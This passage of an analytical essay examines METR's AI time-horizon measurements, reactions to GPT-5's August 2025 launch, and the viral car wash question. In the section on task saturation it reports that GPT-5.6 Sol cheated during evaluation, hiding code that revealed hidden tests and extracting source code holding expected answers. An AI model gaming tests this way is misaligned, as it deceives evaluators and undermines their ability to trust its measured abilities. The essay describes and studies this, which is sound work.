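| 4 hours | 27% |
| 8 hours | 12% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about 46 minutes long. For a 99% chance, the task can take only about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

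Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. With the slope in the table, the 80% figure would have been about 1 hour 50 minutes. Someone who needs dependable results and someone who wants to know what is becoming possible can therefore reasonably form very different impressions of the same model.

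The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people take to do them, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who were timed knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code.

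A model's chance of success can be far from even on individual tasks of the same length as its time horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its results varied this much even within a fairly uniform set of software tasks. Anyone who wanted examples of GPT-5 failing could have kept drawing them from the tasks it always failed.

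Differences between fields are larger still. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. If those horizons grew as fast as software horizons have recently, they would be about two years behind.

### From two seconds to a working week

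The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, except for the last row, which comes from press coverage of its November 2026 update.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
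| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | |

METR changed its methods over time, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from a January 2026 revision called Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes are far too small to explain the rise from seconds to hours.

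In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. METR reported faster growth when it later enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
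| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change of tasks explains part of the difference. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, which makes the line between them steeper. But the older tasks also show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the new tasks. One reason the figures since 2019 agree so closely is that METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

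On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

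Some of the coverage obscured how much the pace had changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both give the doubling time in the original graph as four months, which makes 3.6 months look like little change. METR's original figure was seven months, and the drop to 3.6 means that the horizon grows about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

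Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Going from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings. Models would get there in about April 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, and in about March 2027 if each takes 3.6 months.

### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon measured in hours has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. But METR can measure time horizons well only while it has tasks that the best models often fail, and by early 2026 it had few left. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated.

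Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated at eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Another 66 were very short tasks that frontier models almost always get right. Easy tasks don't help much in estimating a strong model's time horizon. With the slope used in the example above, a model with a 20-hour horizon would succeed on 98.7% of one-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would succeed on 99.8%.

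Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how a nearly full benchmark made Opus 4.6's time horizon hard to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would be no higher than Opus 4.5's estimate, and the upper end would be several doublings above it.

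In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The same day, it listed Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Plotting that figure as exactly 16 would show only a small gain over Opus 4.6. But because the tasks limited the measurement, the models might have been improving a lot or only slightly.

Cheating can also make a time horizon estimate useless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

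| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the scoring rule alone accounts for a difference of more than 16 months of progress. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

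The standard rule of scoring cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants the work done honestly. But the model might have solved the task if cheating had been impossible, so 11.3 hours may understate its capability. The 270-hour figure doesn't measure what it could do without cheating either. A single entry on the graph therefore can't distinguish a less capable model from a capable one that cheated.

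Longer tasks should reduce the uncertainty, but Cotra doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful once they reach several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, while a month-long software project usually divides into parts. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than as one thousand-hour task.

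If long projects are mostly collections of shorter jobs, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a whole team would need. Under that measure, a project that many people can work on at once would count as easier than one that takes the same total hours but can't be split.

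### How far the results depend on the statistics

As METR's tasks ran out, its choices about curve fitting began to matter more. METR tested some of these choices on Opus 4.6, then the top-performing model it had measured, and one result is directly relevant to silly mistakes.

The standard curve assumes that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. These failures make the fitted curve flatter, which can push the point where it crosses 50% to a longer task length. METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

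The model's mistakes on easy tasks had raised its 50% time horizon, the best-known measure, by a third. They had also lowered its 80% horizon, which matters more to someone who needs reliable work. METR tried other curves, some less sensitive to these mistakes. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version that gave every model the same slope made the best predictions on held-out tasks.

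A handful of tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so contamination is possible. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The fall came almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is also strong on other tasks of that type. METR suspects that the fall mainly reflects how noisy a small set of tasks can be.

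The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the latest 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

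ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found an effect in the other direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

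The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. Horizons of one, two and four hours might become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, but each is still double the one before. An error that grows with task length could change the trend. For example, METR may have had stronger professionals do the harder tasks. Its times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than the graph suggests. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

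If the measured time horizon is wrong but its growth rate is right, the damage to a forecast is limited. A horizon that is twice its true value makes the forecast early by one doubling time, or about four months.

A different statistical problem does affect the pace. METR's method assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI depends on human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship is close to what METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

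Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour. Some of the measured acceleration may therefore reflect the tasks in that range. Fithian's result can't explain the later growth in the same way, because that growth was entirely above the easy stretch. The time horizon rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in just under a year, which implies a doubling time of a little over three months. Even the ends of Opus 4.6's wide interval give doubling times of about two and five months, both shorter than the original seven. This is a comparison of two models rather than a fitted trend, but it is hard to reconcile with a stall.

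### Tasks that need judgement

Most of the evidence of rapid growth comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that get the right result. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's results already greatly overstate what AI does in real research work.

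METR's November update included some tasks of this harder-to-check kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are more informative than a viral failure, because METR chose the tasks for their relevance to automating AI research and tested recent models on them. They are good evidence that frontier models in late 2026 were much weaker at some kinds of judgement than at coding, but they do not show that this ability had stopped improving. METR rated evaluations designed by newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That rating is more favourable than the headline claim that no design was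 useful, though researchers might still choose not to use a design that is close to good enough.

Two ratings on a coarse scale can't give a doubling time. Faisal notes that METR had only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them, and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Anyone who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to research that depends on judgement is therefore assuming that progress there, which METR has not measured, is as fast as in software.

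## The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two months after Apple's puzzle paper. Within hours, users were sharing the model's absurd mistakes, and commentators soon announced that AI progress was slowing. In the same week, METR published an estimate of the model's time horizon that fitted the long-run trend in time horizons.

### What OpenAI promised and what users found

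Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first to feel like "a PhD-level expert", according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. On the launch livestream, he called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (PBS, *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*). OpenAI also promised "the best answer, every time" (Fortune, 2025).

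Altman said that GPT-5 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*). The BBC's AI correspondent, who had tried the model before its release, thought it "more like an evolution than revolution".

That evening, Kieran Healy asked ChatGPT how many b's are in "blueberry", which has two. *Blueberry Hill* (Healy, 2025) contains the conversation, in which ChatGPT answered three and kept defending the answer when Healy objected. Another user got the same answer, but minimaxir (2025) reports that people who tried to reproduce the mistake had inconsistent results.

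*GPT-5* (Keegan, 2025) lists more failures. When a user asked which US states have an R in their names, ChatGPT included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. It then offered to draw a map of the states, and the map was wrong too. Some charts in OpenAI's launch presentation were also faulty.

### Which part of the system failed

In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" referred to a system of several models. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a program called a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" models answered instead. Paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves, and those on the most expensive plan also got GPT-5 Pro, which reasoned for even longer.

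On 8 August, Altman posted that the router had been broken for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber". He also promised to show users more clearly which model was answering them. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduced the post.

A broken router would explain poor answers to hard questions, which should have gone to the reasoning model. It explains the "blueberry" mistake less well, because a working router might also have classified such a short question as easy and sent it to the fast model. One programmer reported getting the mistake consistently from the fast chat model through OpenAI's developer service, where no router was involved. The model therefore most likely made the mistake because it answered immediately instead of spelling out the word first, as happened with many of the "strawberry" errors.

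| Failure | Most likely source | Evidence about the strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Three b's in "blueberry" | The fast model answering without reasoning | Very little, since the posts don't show which model replied |
| Wrong list of states | Probably the fast model | Very little, for the same reason |
| Wrong map | The list, and perhaps the drawing as well | Very little |
| Faulty charts on the livestream | OpenAI's presentation | None, unless GPT-5 made the charts unaided |
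| Poor answers to hard questions on the first day | The broken router | None, if the reasoning model never saw the questions |

OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI restored them for paying users after the router failed. Many people who asked for GPT-4o back missed its personality, so their complaints were poor evidence about what GPT-5 could do.

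OpenAI published rates for ordinary factual errors. On prompts resembling normal ChatGPT use, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and GPT-5 Thinking's were about 80% less likely than o3's. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, and o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

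OpenAI chose which of these results to publish, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. But each result compares two models on the same kind of question. Forecasters need such comparisons, and the blueberry posts lacked them.

### The claims of a slowdown

Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch, collected early reactions. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, wrote, "We are seeing the plateau". Gary Marcus wrote that AI had reached "a point of diminishing returns". The newsletter's author had called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release", but decided within a day that this was too hasty.

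After the launch, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". He promised a fuller explanation, but GPT-5 was still the only reason he had given when Zvi (2025) examined the claim a month after the launch in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. Zvi thought the claim reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but wrong for the longer periods that matter to policy. One disappointing model can make AGI within a few months less likely without ruling it out within five years.

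David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, made a better argument. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning the prediction that one leading model would start improving itself and leave all its rivals behind. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* quotes his main evidence, that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". His argument doesn't depend on GPT-5's mistakes with blueberries or maps, and he did not deny that the models were improving.

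The evidence for clustering was good. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found GPT-5 roughly level with models from Google and xAI on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on two tests of abstract puzzles. On a benchmark of research skills, its lead was smaller than the margin of error. Saturation might explain the similar GPQA scores, but not the puzzle results, because GPT-5 scored well below the maximum on those tests.

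The clustering of companies' models is evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025. It isn't evidence of how fast the whole group is moving, because companies that all improve quickly can stay close together. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released a month earlier. If horizons double every six and a half months, that gap represents about two months of progress. A two-month gap could also occur if progress were much faster or slower.

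Marcus made the broadest case in a New York Times essay, citing errors in counting and simple mathematics and concluding that "GPT-5 shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He also called the model a step forward and acknowledged that it made things up less often. Zvi objected that people had gone looking for the counting and riddle errors, and that the errors came from the default version of GPT-5 instead of Thinking or Pro. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, agreed that such models can give poor answers to basic mathematics questions, but thought the essay would mislead readers about the models' mathematical ability.

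Marcus and his critics disagreed less about dates than the essay's headline implied. The headline called imminent superintelligence a fever dream, but when asked on social media about AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus replied that 8 to 15 was a range they might agree on. Zvi remarked that a technology so important would still be imminent by most standards if it arrived in about a decade.

### Why the comparison with o3 made GPT-5 look small

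METR had estimated o3's time horizon at 92 minutes, which a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* compares with 137 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon was therefore about 1.5 times as long, which seems a small gain for a model that people had awaited for more than two years.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 gives a very different impression. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. The time between releases differed across the three pairs of models, so the growth has to be converted to a rate. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and a 25-fold increase is 4.6 doublings, so the time horizon doubled every 6.2 months on average.

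| Comparison | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33 months | 36 times | 6.4 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25 times | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 months | 1.5 times | 6.5 months |

The pace is almost the same in all three rows. GPT-5 looked like a small step from o3 because it came out less than four months later. The close agreement is partly luck, since each time horizon is uncertain, and METR later revised several of these estimates. But METR notes that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects different models in similar ways, so ratios between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves.

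OpenAI had released only one major update, GPT-3.5, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, among others, and its rivals released strong models too. Users were already accustomed to most of the improvement over GPT-4 by the time GPT-5 appeared.

OpenAI could easily have given the name GPT-5 to a different model. Transformer suggests that giving it to o3 would have avoided the bad headlines. By METR's estimates at the time, o3 was a 17-fold improvement on GPT-4, and it came out 25 months later. OpenAI could then have called the August model GPT-5.1, and the same progress would probably have led to much less talk of AI progress stalling.

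### Expectations for the time horizon

Whether GPT-5 beat or missed the trend depends on which trend is used. The time horizon METR measures had doubled every seven months over the long run, but about every four months among recent models. Extrapolating from o3's 92 minutes to GPT-5's release date gives about 2 hours 13 minutes on the slower trend and about 2 hours 55 minutes on the faster one. GPT-5 measured 2 hours 17 minutes, just above the slower trend and well below the faster one.

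METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", but Transformer notes that the result was below some expectations. Before the launch, one forecaster who had extrapolated the faster trend gave a median of 2.75 hours. GPT-5 fell about 28 minutes short of that, only about a month of progress at the faster rate.

A disappointing result can still be a good reason to revise a forecast if the forecaster had said what to expect. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes an earlier view that reinforcement learning could plausibly bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. That didn't happen, and the paper lowers the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by 2033 from 50% to 45%.

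The same post estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. This suggested that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical average, though a one-time jump with o3 might explain the difference. The author therefore became less confident in an extreme acceleration and more confident that fairly fast progress would continue, and neither conclusion depends on whether the model could spell "blueberry".

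### A model trained with less computing power

Many people assumed that GPT-5 was a test of whether much larger training runs still produced better models. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much computing power for training as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less computing power for training than GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI had released earlier that year.

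Their explanation depends on the difference between two stages of training. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In *post-training*, the company teaches it to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so productive that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a company could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

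Epoch illustrates this with approximate costs: a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods might need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training under the new ones. OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding. These dollar figures cover only the final training run, and Epoch thinks the total cost of developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

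GPT-5 couldn't show that another hundredfold increase would fail, because OpenAI hadn't tried one. Marcus replied that OpenAI had repeatedly implied that the model would be scaled up, and that if it wasn't, the company must have known that scaling no longer brought worthwhile gains. His argument has some merit, and Redwood Research's post also took GPT-5's modest pre-training as some evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from doing more.

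GPT-4.5 is better evidence for that view, because OpenAI did make it much larger. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. By mid-2025, improving post-training was probably a better investment than pre-training larger models. But a company that moves its money from a weaker method to a stronger one can keep improving its models at the same pace, and the time horizon measures the combined result of both methods.

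The new method also had limits, because post-training gets more expensive to scale up as it grows. Tripling it adds only 2% to the cost of training when it is 1% of the total, but doubles the cost when it is half the total. Epoch expected the fastest growth in post-training to last little more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. A sceptic could reasonably have forecast a slowdown on these grounds, but would have needed figures on cost and returns to support it.

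### What the launch failed to deliver

The sceptics were right that GPT-5 fell short of what OpenAI had promised. The system was supposed to provide "the best answer, every time", but it repeatedly answered that "blueberry" has three b's. Users had no reason to care whether the router or the fast model was at fault, because OpenAI sold them the whole system and said it would choose the model for them. Keegan pointed out that such mistakes might be understandable in a technical preview, but that OpenAI was selling its models to schools, hospitals and government agencies. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

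The reply that GPT-5 was on trend also relied heavily on one measure, based mostly on software tasks. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was only 26 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% time horizon. METR warned that AI agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on its tests. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

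Even in programming, code that passes tests may not be useful. In the summer of 2025, METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. The time horizon was good evidence that software capability was still growing quickly, but it couldn't establish that GPT-5 was as useful as its promoters claimed or that other abilities were growing at the same rate.

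### The next eight months

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model specialised for programming, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. That was only 18% longer than the time horizon of GPT-5, released about 15 weeks earlier. Taken alone, the increase implies a doubling time of 14 months, which could look like a slowdown. METR still judged the model to be on trend, because the estimate fell between the values projected from doubling times of four and seven months. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

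Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The longest horizon of any company's model had therefore more than doubled since August, though the horizon of OpenAI's models had barely grown that autumn. Gains vary too much between releases for any single release, disappointing or impressive, to show the overall pace.

Some experienced users noticed the difference in their own work. In January 2026, Willison described GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as an "inflection point", at which a small improvement suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. This is one programmer's impression, but it concerns usefulness, which METR's tests could not settle. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the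 two years before.

By February 2026, the predictions of a plateau looked badly wrong. Even a careful forecaster who had rejected the talk of a wall seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. The forecast, in Redwood Research's post, was that time horizons would double about every 170 days, which would have taken the best model from GPT-5's level to just under five hours by then. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap is uncertain because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime and the 95% interval started at 5.3 hours.

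METR's own worst-case projection also proved too low for the industry as a whole. In November, METR extrapolated OpenAI's progress aggressively to estimate the longest horizon the company's models might plausibly reach by April 2026, which came to 13 hours 25 minutes. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR's method did not strictly fail, because the projection did not cover Anthropic and assumed no major breakthrough. But a government that had used the figure as an upper limit for all companies would have seen it exceeded within five months.

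Sacks's observation about competition held up better than the claims of a slowdown. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on METR's measure, and no company had left the others permanently behind. Krishnan was also right if he meant only that AGI would not arrive within a few months. Neither point supported the conclusion many people had drawn in August that AI was approaching its limits.

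## The car wash question and the gap between free and frontier models

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. The post reached Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

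IBM describes two main reactions on social media. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, and one wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test". Defenders blamed the question for being unclear. Some of the best models of the time also failed, so another common defence of AI after a viral failure, that the model was old or weak, is only partly true here.

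### Fifty-three models, ten times each

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model and asked it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Release | Correct answers out of 10, February 2026 |
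|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | February 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 |

Wunderlich published the results four days after Kévin's post, so companies had almost certainly not trained these models on the question. Later tests can't rule out such training.

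GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less than three months old and among the strongest models available. METR had estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at over five hours, yet the model failed the car wash question in all ten runs. One of its answers was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model from a year earlier, never failed. Flash Lite did better than Opus 4.5 on this question, so the question is a poor guide to general capability.

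It also makes OpenAI's models look as if they got worse after GPT-5. Default settings probably explain most of the apparent decline. Wunderlich used them for every model, and by default GPT-5 reasoned before answering while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not.

Some of the correct answers on the first try were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In each of the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk."

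Wunderlich also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". They were clicking one of two buttons without much thought, so this doesn't mean that more than a quarter of adults would actually leave the car at home. But 71.5% is a fairer baseline for the models than 100%, and only seven of the 53 models did better.

### What the reasoning switch changes

Most people use chatbots through an app, where the company or the user decides whether the model reasons before answering. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks tested the apps directly, asking about a car wash 100 feet away. On 3 May 2026, 30 of 51 answers were correct.

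With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Horrocks suspects that they share one response path, which would make this closer to one failure than four. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. It replied that driving 100 feet to a car wash because the car is dirty "is how a joke starts". xAI's Grok 4.3 failed after two seconds of reasoning in its default mode, which sets the reasoning time automatically. In Expert mode, it reasoned for 23 seconds and got the answer right.

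Horrocks ran each configuration only once per round, which is not enough to show change over time. DeepSeek's R1 failed in April and passed in May, and Horrocks credits an update. But a model that is right half the time would fail and then pass a quarter of the time, even without an update.

### Why the distance wins

The usual explanation is that "50 metres" strongly suggests walking, and that the model overlooks the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking seven open models about a car wash and a coffee shop, each at the same 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that took this into account would prefer driving by about the same margin at every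 distance.

None of the seven behaved like that. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount:

preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − a constant

The researchers measured preference as the logarithm of the odds of "walk" against "drive", so zero means no preference and a negative number means a preference for driving.

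| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Where it starts to favour driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | At every distance |

For Qwen3-32B, the need for the car reduced the odds in favour of walking 10 metres from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1, far too little to change its answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to fetch coffee from 10 metres away.

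This is good evidence for the explanation in these models, but none of them was a frontier model, and they had to answer without writing anything first. To test stronger models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the reason for choosing the more laborious option, so a model that understands the situation should change its answer. The table gives July 2026 results for five of the ten models. The middle column covers questions like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination.

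| Model | Correct when an object has to be there | Took the laborious option when there was no need (all types) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 17% |
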